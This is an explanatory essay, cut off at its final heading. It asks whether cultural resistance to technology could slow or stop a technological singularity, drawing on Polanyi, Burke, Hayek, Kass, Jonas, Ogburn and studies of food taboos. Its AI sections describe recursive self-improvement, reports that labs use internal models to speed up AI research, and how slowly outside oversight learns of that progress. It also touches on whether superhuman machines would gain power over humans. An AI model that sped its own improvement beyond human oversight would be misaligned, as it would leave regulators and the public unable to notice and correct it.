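# Cultural resistance to rapid technological change, and whether it could stop a technological singularity

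## What is cultural resistance, and what would it have to stop?

Cultural resistance to technology is opposition based on shared values, norms or ways of life, expressed through refusal, protest, taboo or law. People have resisted machines, weapons, foods and medical procedures, sometimes for a few years and sometimes for generations. Since the 1950s, mathematicians, and later computer scientists and philosophers, have discussed a technological singularity, a supposed point after which machine intelligence improves itself so fast that human institutions can neither predict nor direct the result. Such a change might leave little time for resistance of any kind. AI companies now use their own models to speed up AI research, so whether cultural resistance could slow or prevent a singularity has become a practical question.

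### Resistance and its neighbours

Friction is the slow uptake of a technology because of cost, habit, training or institutions, and it slows many technologies that nobody objects to. For example, a hospital may keep paper records because software is expensive and its nurses have no time for courses. Members of a threatened trade do object, but to losing their income, and many would stop objecting if they got a pension or an equally good job. Regulation can serve several motives. Legislators may ban a practice because most voters find it repugnant, because an industry has lobbied against a rival, or because two radio services would otherwise jam each other. Only the first kind of ban expresses cultural resistance. Resistance can also happen without law, as when families in a religious community never buy a device that any shop would sell them.

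One way to tell the motives apart is to ask what would end the reluctance. Lower prices, training and time reduce friction, and compensation addresses the fear of losing income. Cultural resistance persists even when the technology is cheap, easy to use and harmless to the objector's earnings, because the objection is about how people ought to live. The test is limited because a craft can be both a livelihood and a way of life, and a weaver who defends his loom may not know which he is defending.

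Several causes of resistance mix in New Jersey's petrol stations. In 1949 the state's legislature banned drivers from filling their own tanks. Its stated reason was fire safety, but by the usual account established station owners had pressed for the ban after a competitor cut his prices by letting customers serve themselves. Other states dropped similar rules over the following decades, but New Jersey kept its ban for more than seventy years. By then many residents saw pump attendants as part of the state's way of life, and polls found majorities for keeping them. Friction played a part too, because drivers who had never filled their own tanks lacked practice, even if they had no objection to doing it. A trade's self-interest had led to a regulation, and the regulation to a habit that grew into something like a shared value. Counting the state's self-service pumps would not have explained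 why there were none, and figures on how many firms or households use AI likewise don't explain why the rest don't use it.

Resistance can have four effects on a technology.

| Effect | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | The technology arrives later | South Africa's government, which saw television as a danger to morals and to Afrikaner culture, kept it out until the 1970s |
| Confinement | The technology is absent from some places only | Old Order Amish families do not own cars, while their neighbours drive |
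| Redirection | The technology arrives in a changed form | Lift makers sell a setting that stops at every floor, for Jews who will not press a button on the Sabbath |
| Halt | The technology arrives nowhere | Nobody has credibly reported the birth of a cloned human being, thirty years after Dolly the sheep |

How a case is classified depends on the area under study. South Africa's ban delayed television for South Africans, but worldwide it was a case of confinement, because engineers elsewhere kept improving the sets and cameras that the country eventually bought. A halt is always provisional, because one success anywhere ends it, and technical difficulty may partly explain why it has lasted so long. The area under study matters far more for superhuman AI than for a consumer product, because a country can keep television out by refusing it but may still have to live with superhuman AI built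 elsewhere.

### Where the idea of a singularity comes from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving in the ordinary way. The function 1/x, for instance, grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero, and has no value at zero. Ulam (1958) applied the word to history in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary of his fellow mathematician. He recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. Later writers credit the word to von Neumann, but it is unclear from Ulam's sentence which of the two men used it. The sentence also contains nothing about intelligent machines.

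The British statistician I. J. Good (1959) wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* that once people had designed a good enough machine, they could set it to design a better one, and an "explosion" would follow. He thought that whether it ended in utopia or in the extermination of humanity would depend on how the machines handled the problem. His better-known article, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which many writers date to 1965, gave the argument for such an explosion. It defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones again, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be the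 last invention that people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

The philosopher Chalmers observes that people now often use "singularity" to mean the intelligence explosion itself. Keeping the terms separate is clearer. The intelligence explosion is the proposed mechanism, and the singularity is the loss of prediction and control that may follow.

Good's argument gives a reason to expect continued improvement, but whether the improvement also speeds up depends on how long each round takes. Suppose a machine needs two years to design a successor twice as capable as itself, and each later generation takes half as long as the one before to do the same. The intervals are then 2, 1, ½, ¼ years and so on, which add up to four years. Three new generations appear in the first three and a half years and all the others in the last six months. Capability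 grows in proportion to one over the time left, so it has a singularity at four years, just as 1/x has one at zero. Real machines would run into limits of energy, hardware and experiment long before their capability became infinite, but most of the change would still come at the end. If each improvement is instead harder to find than the last and takes longer, the intervals have no finite sum and there is no explosion.

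Researchers still disagree about which of these patterns AI will follow. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the claim that AI will soon do all the work of AI research from the claim that progress will then accelerate until it reaches superintelligence. An explosion in his sense requires a feedback loop that speeds up even with a fixed stock of computing hardware. More capable models provide more research labour, which raises the total research effort and so produces more capable models. A shortage of computing power for experiments could weaken the loop, because extra labour would then add little to the total effort. Recent evidence has led Davidson to consider an explosion somewhat more likely, but he still thinks it is far from inevitable.

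Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, combined Ulam's word with Good's mechanism in his essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. It might come from AI, but large computer networks might also "wake up", interfaces might become so close that their users counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity, because he thought accelerating progress without it would bring only a glut of riches that nobody could properly absorb. He expected superhuman intelligence to bring "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control", which he did not think laws or customs could prevent.

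Mareš (2026), in *Technological Singularity*, interprets the singularity as a modern myth with the structure of older tales of apocalypse and salvation, and asks whether technology elites use it to justify their ambitions for power. His reading does not settle whether machines can improve themselves, but it bears on resistance because people respond to what they expect of a technology as well as to what it does. The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, defines a social singularity as a break in social dynamics caused by the expectation of a technological singularity, before one has occurred. He complains that forecasts of runaway AI tend to leave society out, and cites one model that assumes no outside disruption apart from limited resources, which therefore cannot be used to test whether resistance would make a difference.

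### What makes a transition uncontrollable

A transition is uncontrollable when change comes faster than institutions can notice it, deliberate and act. If a government needs three months to learn of a new capability, six to agree on a response and nine to put it into force, it can respond in time only to developments that take longer than eighteen months to become serious. Vinge expected the decisive event to surprise perhaps even the researchers involved, and he wondered what would happen "a month or two (or a day or two) after that", which is less time than legislatures take to act.

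Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the AI abilities most relevant to AI research are rising fast and becoming harder to measure, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a 20 November post from the evaluation nonprofit METR. Two weeks earlier, METR had published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of the company that makes the Claude models. According to figures quoted from it in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's scores on standard tests had grown since October 2025 at about 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and AI accounted for most of the acceleration.

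Test scores may overstate what AI can do. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that records of real work inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks than extrapolations from benchmarks imply. Both objections affect estimates of how soon AI could run research without people. Neither gives much reason to think that institutions are keeping up with AI, and the record of 2026 suggests that they are slow even to notice its progress.

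In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of 15 July had posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold. The review became public on 5 November, sixteen weeks later. By then, according to dates given by The Indian Express, Anthropic had finished training two newer models. If METR is right about the risk, the delay did no harm on this occasion.

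Part of the lag comes from where the research takes place. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that most of the work happens inside the leading laboratories, so outside observers and policy makers struggle to judge its speed. Anthropic had invited METR in, then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Requirements for independent audits are taking shape slowly, through state laws, agreements with the White House and disputes in Congress. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that until those requirements are in place, the companies decide whether to let outsiders in.

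### Development and deployment

Development means making a technology more capable, and deployment means putting it to use in the wider world. Jedlička borrows the historian Roland's image of a door that an inventor opens and other people decide whether to walk through. People make choices at both invention and adoption. Refusing to adopt an ordinary consumer product is usually enough to stop it, because a car or a food that nobody buys has little effect on anyone.

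AI is different because its developers use it to develop more AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) succeeded in October at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. People remain central to the work, according to the company, and success varies widely by type of task. But none of this work depends on the public using chatbots. The Indian Express reports that the models behind the acceleration at Anthropic were unreleased. Even if the public refused every AI product on the market, the loop that Good described could still run between a laboratory's staff and its internal models.

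Products are also a poor guide to the speed of AI development. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), the blogger thezvi concedes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress has continued at the same rate, apart from one jump. But the acceleration becomes clear once the chart includes unreleased models. People who judge AI by the version on their phones are therefore judging an earlier stage of the technology than the one its developers work with.

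Public resistance to the deployment of a technology can also hinder its development. Companies buy chips and hire researchers with money from customers and from investors who hope for future revenue. Data centres need land, electricity and permits, which local people can contest. Researchers can decline to work for a company that their friends and families despise. But these pressures are indirect, unlike a law that restricts research itself, and a rich enough backer can make up for lost customers. Jedlička adds that those who want to use a new technology now often pay others to develop it. He has armed forces and governments in mind, and neither has to wait for consumer demand.

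## Why might culture protect a society from change it cannot control?

Resistance would be of little use if it only made good inventions arrive late. The case that it protects people starts from a comparison of speeds: technology can change faster than the people who have to live with it. Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. People and institutions can adapt only at a limited rate.
2. Change above that rate does damage that nobody can undo.
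3. Culture changes slowly, and people raised in it object to what breaks with it.
4. Their objections slow the change or expose its harms.
5. So culture protects a society from change that it cannot control.

No single writer made the whole of this argument. It draws on economic history, political philosophy, social psychology and bioethics, and some of the writers who contributed to it would have rejected its conclusion.

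### Rates of change and adjustment

The economic historian Karl Polanyi (1944), in *The Great Transformation*, argued for the first two premises from the history of English enclosures. From the late fifteenth century, landlords hedged off open fields and commons, and many turned ploughland into sheep pasture. Sheep farming needed few workers, so villagers lost their work, and landlords often pulled down their houses too. Polanyi acknowledged that enclosure made the country richer. Enclosed land was worth two or three times as much as open land, and the wool eventually gave work to spinners and weavers. But he argued that whether people who had lost one living could find another depended on how fast the old work disappeared compared with how fast new work grew.

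Suppose a county loses 300 farm jobs a year while its wool trade creates 200. After ten years, 3,000 farm jobs are gone and 1,000 households have nothing to live on. If the government can hold the losses to 200 a year, the same 3,000 jobs disappear over fifteen years, and the wool trade creates enough jobs to replace them. The county ends up with the same economy either way, but nobody goes hungry during the slower change.

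An obvious objection to the first premise is that the rate of adjustment is not fixed. In *Resistance to New Technology*, the social psychologist Martin Bauer (1995) estimated that public controversy broke out in Europe about 20 years after the first innovations in nuclear power, 12 to 15 years after those in information technology and 8 to 10 years after those in biotechnology. He concluded that the public was becoming more sensitive to technological issues. His press figures are thin evidence for a trend, since they cover only three technologies and come from German and Italian sources. A society that has noticed a problem also still has to act on it. Even so, an argument that relies on a limit to the rate of adjustment is weaker if that limit can change.

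For the second premise, Polanyi pointed to Spain, where expanding sheep farming eroded the soil so badly that it never recovered. Damage to a society is harder to judge. In his foreword to the 2001 edition of Polanyi's book, the economist Joseph Stiglitz explained that rapid change destroys people's old ways of coping before they have developed new ones. His example was Russia after communism, where reformers introduced markets before the laws and institutions that markets need. The economy shrank by almost half, and the share of people in poverty rose from 2% to nearly 50%. The economic damage was not permanent, since incomes recovered in the 2000s, but that was too late for people who had died in the meantime.

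Polanyi argued that if the first effect of a change is harmful, people should treat the harm as final until somebody shows that it is not. This is a reasonable rule for a government facing an unfamiliar change, but it does not establish that most such harm is permanent. Polanyi himself called the enclosures "ultimately beneficial".

### Slow culture and the knowledge in it

The American writer Stewart Brand gave the best-known account of the third premise in his book *The Clock of the Long Now* (1999). He divided a civilisation into six layers that change at different speeds. Saffo and Brand's *Pace Layers Thinking* (2015) lists them, from fastest to slowest, as fashion, commerce, infrastructure, governance, culture and nature. The fast layers experiment, while the slow ones constrain them and absorb a little of what they produce. "Fast gets all our attention, slow has all the power," Brand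 wrote in a passage that *The Culture Layer* (2021) reproduces. A clothing fad can spread through a city in a season, while ideas about what parents owe their children may take generations to change. A business that offends those ideas will face opposition from customers and, before long, from legislators.

Brand thought a healthy civilisation needed both fast and slow layers, and he did not want the slow ones to win every time, since they have nothing new to absorb if the fast ones stop experimenting. His scheme describes how layers usually behave, but a layer can change speed. In *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (1997), an attack on human cloning, the American bioethicist Leon Kass complained that people now had to apologise for opinions about parenthood and marriage that almost everyone had counted as the core of their culture's wisdom twenty-five years before. Many power stations last longer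 than twenty-five years, so if Kass was right, culture had changed faster than infrastructure, which Brand places two layers above it.

In *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), the politician and writer Edmund Burke gave a reason to defer to custom beyond its slowness to change. He praised the English for their "sullen resistance to innovation", and argued that since each person's stock of reason is small, people do better to draw on "the general bank and capital of nations and of ages". He also defended prejudice, by which he meant a settled judgement that people act on without working it out afresh. He admired thinkers who looked for the latent wisdom in a prejudice before trying to get rid of it, and he thought that they seldom failed to find some. Burke was writing about politics and morals, but his argument also applies to any custom that a new technology would disturb.

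The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *Law, Legislation and Liberty* that people adopt many practices by accident or for some other purpose, and keep those that experience proves valuable. A practice can therefore be useful even if nobody designed it and nobody can explain why it works. Hayek (1960) argued in *The Constitution of Liberty* that people who cannot foresee the consequences of their actions should keep to rules that have served well on the whole.

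*The Earthling's Secret Weapon*, by the philosopher Neil Levy (2016), describes two expeditions that show how much such knowledge can matter. In 1861, explorers crossing Australia received cakes that Aboriginal people had made from the seeds of the nardoo plant. When the explorers later made their own, they ground the seeds and mixed the powder with water, as they had seen others do, but did not roast the seeds first. Their cakes filled their stomachs but deprived them of vitamin B, and probably hastened their deaths. A cook could follow the full recipe without knowing what the roasting did. In the Arctic, everyone on a well-equipped British expedition died after ice trapped their ships off King William Island in 1846. Half a century later, the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen survived two winters there because the Netsilik Inuit taught him how.

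These cases support Burke and Hayek on the knowledge in custom, but they don't support resistance to change. Amundsen survived because he adopted practices that were new to him. The explorers in Australia refused further help from people they considered their inferiors, so attachment to their own ways contributed to their deaths. The recipes also worked because generations of people had tested them in the same desert or on the same ice. A device with no precedent has no such record, so custom has much less to offer when change is most radical.

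Hayek himself did not side with those who resist change. In his 1960 postscript, *Why I Am Not a Conservative*, he argued that conservatives may slow an undesirable development but cannot stop it, because they offer no other direction. Miller notes in *Hayek's Constitution of Liberty* that Hayek preferred a party that "favors free growth and spontaneous evolution". This preference follows from his theory that customs improve by trial and error. On that view, a society that blocks new trials also stops accumulating the experience that made its old rules worth keeping.

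### Whether objections slow anything

Polanyi's main evidence for the fourth premise is the English Crown's campaign against enclosure from the 1490s to the 1640s. Kings and their councils used statutes and royal courts to try to stop landlords from emptying villages. Nineteenth-century historians thought the campaign failed. One of them, James Gairdner, took Parliament's repeated Acts as a sign that nobody obeyed them. John Hales, a reformer who tried to gather evidence against enclosers, found that they had their own servants sworn in as jurors. A landlord might also escape the penalty for converting a field to pasture by ploughing a single furrow across it.

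Polanyi replied that the historians had asked whether the laws stopped enclosure when they should have asked whether the laws slowed it. He argued that people often cannot choose the direction of a change but may be able to choose its pace, and that England escaped grave damage only because the Crown held enclosure to a bearable speed. The distinction is sound, and it matters for every later case of resistance, but it is less certain that the Crown did slow enclosure. Polanyi admits in the same chapter that the laws never seem to have seriously obstructed enclosure, and he does not estimate how fast it would have gone without them. If the laws barely obstructed it, something else may explain why England escaped grave damage.

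It is also doubtful that culture protected England. By custom, villagers had long regarded their houses as belonging to them and their heirs, but this did not stop the landlords. When peasants rose in Kett's Rebellion of 1549, the authorities killed several thousand of them. The landowning party then repealed the enclosure laws and brought about the death of Lord Protector Somerset, who had denounced enclosure. On Polanyi's account, the officials who did most to restrain landlords were themselves innovators, inviting foreign craftsmen, collecting statistics and "flouting custom and tradition". Any protection they gave England came through the power of the state.

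Polanyi described a larger pattern of the same kind in the nineteenth century, which he called the double movement. As markets expanded, a countermovement limited them in particular directions through measures such as factory laws, tariffs and trade unions. Defenders of free markets blamed this protection on the selfishness of landowners, manufacturers and unions, but Polanyi dismissed that explanation as a myth. He pointed out that governments as different as those of Victorian Britain and Bismarck's Prussia adopted similar protective laws after a period of free trade, which suggests that they were reacting to similar harm. But both countries also had landowners, manufacturers and unions, so the similarity does not rule out self-interest. Polanyi thought the countermovement was vital but incompatible with a self-regulating market, so protection could disrupt the economy that the protected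 people depended on.

### Resistance as a signal

A protest that delays nothing may still be useful if somebody learns from it. Bauer compares resistance to acute pain, which draws a person's attention to part of the body, prompts them to judge whether to carry on, and makes them change what they are doing. He argues that resistance similarly leads the managers of a technological project to discuss something they had neglected, reassess the project, and alter or delay it. People who cannot feel pain tend to die early because they don't notice small injuries until they become serious, and a project whose managers ignore resistance runs a similar risk.

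Bauer had seen this happen on a small scale in *Resistance to change* (1991), which followed the introduction of office automation over three years. Users' complaints drew attention to faults in the hardware, software and organisation of the work, and their general scepticism gave way to critical acceptance. Ease of use became a more important criterion in decisions about the system. An office is a favourable setting, though, because the people who complain work for the same employer as those who can fix the fault. Families living near a chemical plant have no such connection with its designers. Bauer also suggests that suppressing public resistance to nuclear power may have contributed to the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 by allowing lower safety standards, but he offers this only as a possible argument and does not test it.

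Bauer acknowledges that resistance can be a false signal, because resisters may exaggerate or report problems that have no real basis, much as an amputee can feel pain in a missing limb. If the managers respond badly, the resistance may become a chronic conflict that no longer carries any information. Even a sound warning shows that something needs to change more reliably than it shows where the fault is.

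*Appeasing the Luddites* (1996), a review of the book in Times Higher Education, complained that the analogy "lacks elasticity" and that Bauer concentrates on the effects of resistance at the expense of its causes. The causes matter in practice because people at the same protest may want different things. A better cooling system might satisfy a protester who wants a safer reactor, but not one who wants no reactor. The analogy also limits what resistance can be for. Pain protects the body that feels it, and in Bauer's theory that body is the technological project. He ultimately judges whether resistance has gone wrong by whether the project ends, so a campaign that shut down a lethal technology would count as a malfunction. His theory explains how resistance redirects a technology better than it explains why anyone should want to stop one.

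### Whether the objectors are right

Kass makes a much stronger claim for resistance than Bauer does. *The Wisdom of Repugnance* argues that people can be right to feel horror at incest or cannibalism without being able to give an adequate reason for it. In crucial cases, Kass writes, repugnance expresses a deep wisdom, "beyond reason's power fully to articulate it". This is close to Burke's view of prejudice, except that Kass finds the wisdom in a feeling rather than a custom.

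Kass concedes that revulsion is not an argument and that people now calmly accept some things that once revolted them. Marriage between people of different races once disgusted many Americans, and in vitro fertilisation, which Kass opposed in the early 1970s, is now routine medicine. He therefore needs a way to recognise the crucial cases, in which revulsion contains wisdom, but if reason cannot fully articulate that wisdom, it is hard to see what the test would be. One critic, in *Gross Prissy Bioethics of Leon Kass*, describes a young scientist who may go home in tears after killing frogs for her experiments. Kass fears that science trains people out of such feelings, whereas the critic holds that the woman keeps her humanity and that it drives her research.

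In a later interview, The Aquila Report's *The Meaning of the Gosnell Trial*, Kass described repugnance as "some kind of wake-up call" containing a "germ of insight". This claim is weaker and easier to defend, because a wake-up call gives people a reason to investigate without settling what they will find. It puts his position close to Bauer's.

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas trusted fear, but not fears inherited from earlier generations. According to the introduction to Jonas (1972) in *Technology and Responsibility*, he thought modern technology had changed ethics in a way that no earlier system had prepared for. Older moral rules dealt mainly with people who were near each other in place and time, whereas a reactor or an altered genome can affect people not yet born. If he is right, the inherited wisdom that Burke valued offers little help with such problems.

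Jonas proposed a "heuristics of fear". People often discover what they value only when they might lose it, so imagining a loss can teach them what to protect. Harm to distant generations does not frighten anyone spontaneously, so Jonas concluded that people have a duty to imagine it and let it move them. He also argued that when the stakes are high enough, they should give more weight to the gloomy forecast than to the hopeful one. *A Reading of the conception of man in Hans Jonas' works* (2004) quotes his aim as acting in ways compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life".

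Such warnings are hard to check afterwards. Claremont Review of Books' *Technology, Philosophy and Faith* quotes his remark that prophets of doom speak to avert it, and that it would be unjust to mock them later because things turned out well. He has a point, but ten years on, a false alarm can look exactly like a disaster averted in time. Someone who fears a new crop may also fear famine, so the heuristic needs a further judgement about which loss would be worse.

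These writers make three separate claims, and people who defend resistance often slide from one to another.

| Claim | Who holds it | When it would protect people |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance slows change | Polanyi; Brand, of slow layers in general; Hayek, who thinks that conservatives can do no more | If the speed of the change is itself harmful |
| Resistance carries information | Bauer; Kass in his later interview; Jonas, of fear that people deliberately cultivate | If someone able to alter the technology learns of the objection and acts in time |
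| Resistance is wise | Burke; Kass, in crucial cases | If objectors pick out harmful changes more reliably than chance would |

Public resistance that delays a vaccine may support the claim about speed and still cause deaths every month, so delay alone does not show that culture protects people. A mistaken rumour about the same vaccine may protect people by leading its makers to find a real fault in their factory, even though the rumour was wrong. The claim about wisdom is the hardest of the three to establish.

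### Ogburn and the opposite diagnosis

In 1922 the American sociologist William Ogburn considered the same difference in speeds and concluded that slow culture was the problem. He used the term "cultural lag" for the time between a material change and the adjustment of customs and institutions to it. The Society for the History of Technology's *William Fielding Ogburn* explains his theory that inventions are new combinations of existing elements, so a larger stock of elements permits more inventions. Ten elements can form 45 different pairs, and twenty can form 190. Inventions therefore tend to accumulate exponentially, while institutions adjust later, after a period of disequilibrium.

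Ogburn's main test case was compensation for injuries at work. Factory machinery maimed far more people than hand tools had, but American courts kept applying rules from the age of the workshop. An injured worker usually had to prove that the employer was at fault, and could lose the case if a workmate had caused the accident. Most states passed compensation laws only after 1910. For decades, this legal tradition left injured workers with little or nothing, and changing the law sooner would have helped them more than slowing the spread of machinery.

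Polanyi and Ogburn agree on the first premise but disagree about the remedy. Floyd Allport's review of Ogburn, *Social Change* (1924), says that the move from farming to industry created maladjustments in family life that lasted until compulsory schooling, juvenile courts and child labour laws arrived. Polanyi would count a child labour law as part of the countermovement that restrained the market, whereas for Ogburn it was a late adjustment. The law was both, since it kept children out of the mills and adapted the legal system to factory work. But the two accounts predict different things about people attached to old ways. Parents who object to sending a child into a factory may help narrow the gap between industry and the law, while judges who cling to old liability rules widen it.

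Exponential growth also limits what slowing change can achieve. Suppose a society can absorb 200 major changes a year, it now faces 100, and the number doubles every ten years. It will reach its limit in ten years. If opponents halve the number of changes each year, it will reach the limit in twenty. The delay equals one doubling time, which is a decade here but would be one year if the number doubled annually. The gain lasts only if the society uses the extra time to increase how fast it can adapt, which was Ogburn's remedy.

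### Levy on culture and superhuman AI

Levy thinks culture makes a threatening singularity less likely even without resistance to technology. Forecasts of an intelligence explosion assume that humans dominate other animals because of their intelligence, and that a more intelligent machine would therefore dominate humans. Levy replies that cumulative culture, the stock of tools and techniques that each generation inherits and improves, explains more of human success than individual intelligence does. The British sailors in the Arctic were no less intelligent than the Inuit. In one experiment he cites, adults used a rake the wrong way round to pull sweets towards them. Chimpanzees turned it over and got more sweets, while children tended to copy the adults. Levy infers that humans have evolved to adopt local methods even when a moment's thought would improve on them.

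He accepts that machines much more intelligent than people will probably appear this century, but he doubts that they would then have power over humans, because intelligence without culture may not be worth much. He also recognizes that nothing prevents machines from acquiring a culture. If they did, he argues, they would have reason to value the continued flourishing of humans, because groups deliberate better when their members differ, and humans would think differently from machines.

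Language models have since weakened the first half of this argument. They learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they begin with much of the inheritance that Levy imagined a machine might lack, although they may still lack skills that nobody has written down. The second half depends on human thinking remaining useful to machines, but they could perhaps get the same variety by building one another differently. Even if human thinking did remain useful, they might need only a few people to provide it.

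## When does holding to tradition protect people, and when does it harm them?

Bitter cassava has harmed people who didn't know every step of preparing it, much as nardoo harmed the explorers in Australia. Cassava roots contain compounds that release cyanide when a cook cuts or crushes them. In the Colombian Amazon, Tukanoan women scrape, grate and wash the roots, boil the liquid into a drink, and leave the fibre and starch for two days before baking them. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate sickness, so a cook who wanted to save work could reasonably conclude that the other steps were pointless. The remaining cyanide causes harm over months or years, too slowly for her to connect it with a change in her cooking. The Portuguese brought cassava from Brazil to Africa in the sixteenth century, but not everyone who grew it there learned how to process it. Parts of Africa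 still have outbreaks of konzo, a permanent paralysis of the legs, when drought or war leads families to cut the processing short.

### Taboos on a Fijian island

*The evolution of cultural adaptations* (Henrich and Henrich, 2010) describes how Native American cooks similarly added lye, ash or lime to maize. This released the vitamin niacin and so prevented pellagra, a deficiency disease that would otherwise have been widespread among people who lived on maize. Henrich and Henrich then tested whether food taboos protect pregnant and breastfeeding women in three villages on Yasawa Island in Fiji from ciguatera, a toxin that builds up along the food chain and reaches its highest levels in large reef fish. It can harm a foetus and pass into breast milk. In a random sample of 60 adults, 58% had suffered fish poisoning at least once.

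The researchers asked mothers about 17 foods. During pregnancy, more than 87% of the women avoided moray eel, barracuda, rock cod, shark and sea turtle, all of which can be toxic. Fewer than 5% avoided staples such as yams and cassava. While breastfeeding, when they needed more food, most women ate turtle again and many ate shark again, which are less toxic than the other three.

To find out whether the taboos worked, Henrich and Henrich collected the histories of 75 women and 269 pregnancies, and compared the women with themselves at other times of life. A woman's chance of fish poisoning was about 7% in an ordinary year, 4.3% a year during pregnancy and 2.7% a year during breastfeeding. Morning sickness explains part of the fall in pregnancy, since it puts many women off all fish for the first three months, but the rate for the last 28 weeks was still about 30% below normal. These figures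 depend on the women's memories, and almost every woman kept the main taboos, so there was no group of rule-breakers for comparison. Henrich and Henrich accept that something else may have lowered the rates. But breastfeeding women reported craving fish, which makes it less likely that they had lost interest in it.

Fewer than 5% of the women said they had learned any of the taboos from experience. Most had learned them from mothers, grandmothers or mothers-in-law, and many had also learned from village elders or from older women respected for their knowledge of medicine and childbirth. Some taboos were broader than necessary. About a fifth of the women avoided meat from land animals, and some avoided freshwater eels, which are harmless but look like morays.

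The islanders also had some idea why they followed the rules. *Local and Traditional Ecological Knowledge of Fish Poisoning in Fiji* lists fish that people elsewhere in Fiji identify as poisonous, and some of those people could say where they thought the toxin was in a moray eel. The taboo is therefore less mysterious than the cassava recipe, although it may also protect an unborn child from harm the mother cannot see.

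### Traditions that do harm

A custom can last even when it harms people. In *Sick Societies* (1992), the American anthropologist Robert Edgerton argued that people often keep practices that damage their health and happiness, and that his colleagues were too ready to find a hidden purpose in them. The Fore of Papua New Guinea, for example, used to eat their dead relatives as an act of mourning. This spread kuru, a fatal brain disease that killed more than 2,500 of them, mostly women and children. The Fore blamed sorcery. Symptoms took years or decades to appear, which made it hard to see that the custom was dangerous, just as it is hard to see that processing cassava is useful when the harm it prevents is slow.

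Food taboos can also harm people. In fishing households in eastern Indonesia, according to *Dietary diversity and fish consumption of mothers and their children*, mothers kept nutritious fish from infants and young children because they believed it caused allergies or upset stomachs. In the wet season, 32% of mothers ate fish when their child did not. *Food Taboos and Cultural Beliefs Influence Food Choice and Dietary Preferences* describes women in South Africa's Eastern Cape who blamed children's ringworm and weak immunity on fish, potatoes or peaches that the mother had eaten while pregnant. Researchers have established no such link. Nearly all societies have food taboos, and Meyer-Rochow (2009) observes in *Food taboos* that many seem to make no sense when compared across cultures.

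The reason people give for a taboo is a poor guide to whether it works. In fishing communities in Madagascar, pregnant women avoid moray eel because they associate it with witchcraft. *Antenatal Food Avoidances in Madagascar Suggest an Evolutionary Link* suggests that such rules may still protect them from real dangers, and the Fijian evidence on moray eel supports this. The Indonesian mothers gave a medical reason for a rule that probably left their children worse fed. This is a problem for Kass and Burke, who trusted a feeling or a custom without requiring its holders to justify it, because a bad custom can seem just as sound as a good one to the people who follow it.

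### Copying when the world changes

A custom can also be sound when people adopt it but become harmful later. Rogers (1988), in *Does biology constrain culture*, built a simple model of this problem. The best behaviour changes with probability u in each generation. Individual learners spend effort finding out what currently works. Copiers avoid that effort by imitating a random member of the previous generation, but they go wrong if that person was wrong or if the best behaviour has changed since.

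Suppose that the right behaviour brings a person 10 units of benefit and finding it uses up 4, so that a learner always ends up with 6. Let u be 0.2. The first few copiers imitate learners and are right 80% of the time, which gives them an average of 8. Because copiers do better than learners, copying spreads. More copiers then imitate other copiers, whose information may be several generations old. By the time 62.5% of the population are copiers, only 60% of copiers are right. They now average 6, the same as learners, so copying stops spreading.

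The average for the whole population is therefore 6, the same as before anybody copied. This is called Rogers' paradox. *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (2025) traces it to a conflict between private and common interest. Each learner has a reason to switch to copying as long as copiers do better, but copiers depend on learners for fresh information, and every switch leaves fewer learners.

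People do benefit from culture, so something must be missing from the model. They may copy selectively. Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007), in *Critical Social Learning*, proposed that people copy first and work things out for themselves only if the copied behaviour proves unsatisfactory. If everyone in the example did this and could recognise failure at once, 80% would keep what they had copied and 20% would learn something better at a loss of 4, raising the average from 6 to 9.2. Other kinds of selectiveness are less effective. *Symmetric conformity functions make decision-making processes independent of the distribution* (2023) reports that a simple rule of copying the most successful people did not remove the paradox, while more flexible strategies may or may not, depending on the details. In a tournament between learning strategies described in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models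 Copy?* (2026), the successful strategies relied mostly on copying and did it well.

Rogers also assumed that one person can discover the right behaviour alone. Boyd and Richerson (1996) point out that this is roughly true of rats, which can learn to eat a new food on their own or get a taste for it by smelling it on another rat's fur. But human culture accumulates, and nobody invents a kayak or the whole cassava process in one lifetime, so a person who refused to copy others would have to do without them.

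Selective copying works only if people can tell when a practice is failing. A fisherman whose net comes up empty knows by evening, but a cook who leaves out a step in preparing cassava may not find out for years. When a failure takes that long to notice, copying the whole practice is safer, as long as the conditions that made it work still hold.

### What slowing change would do

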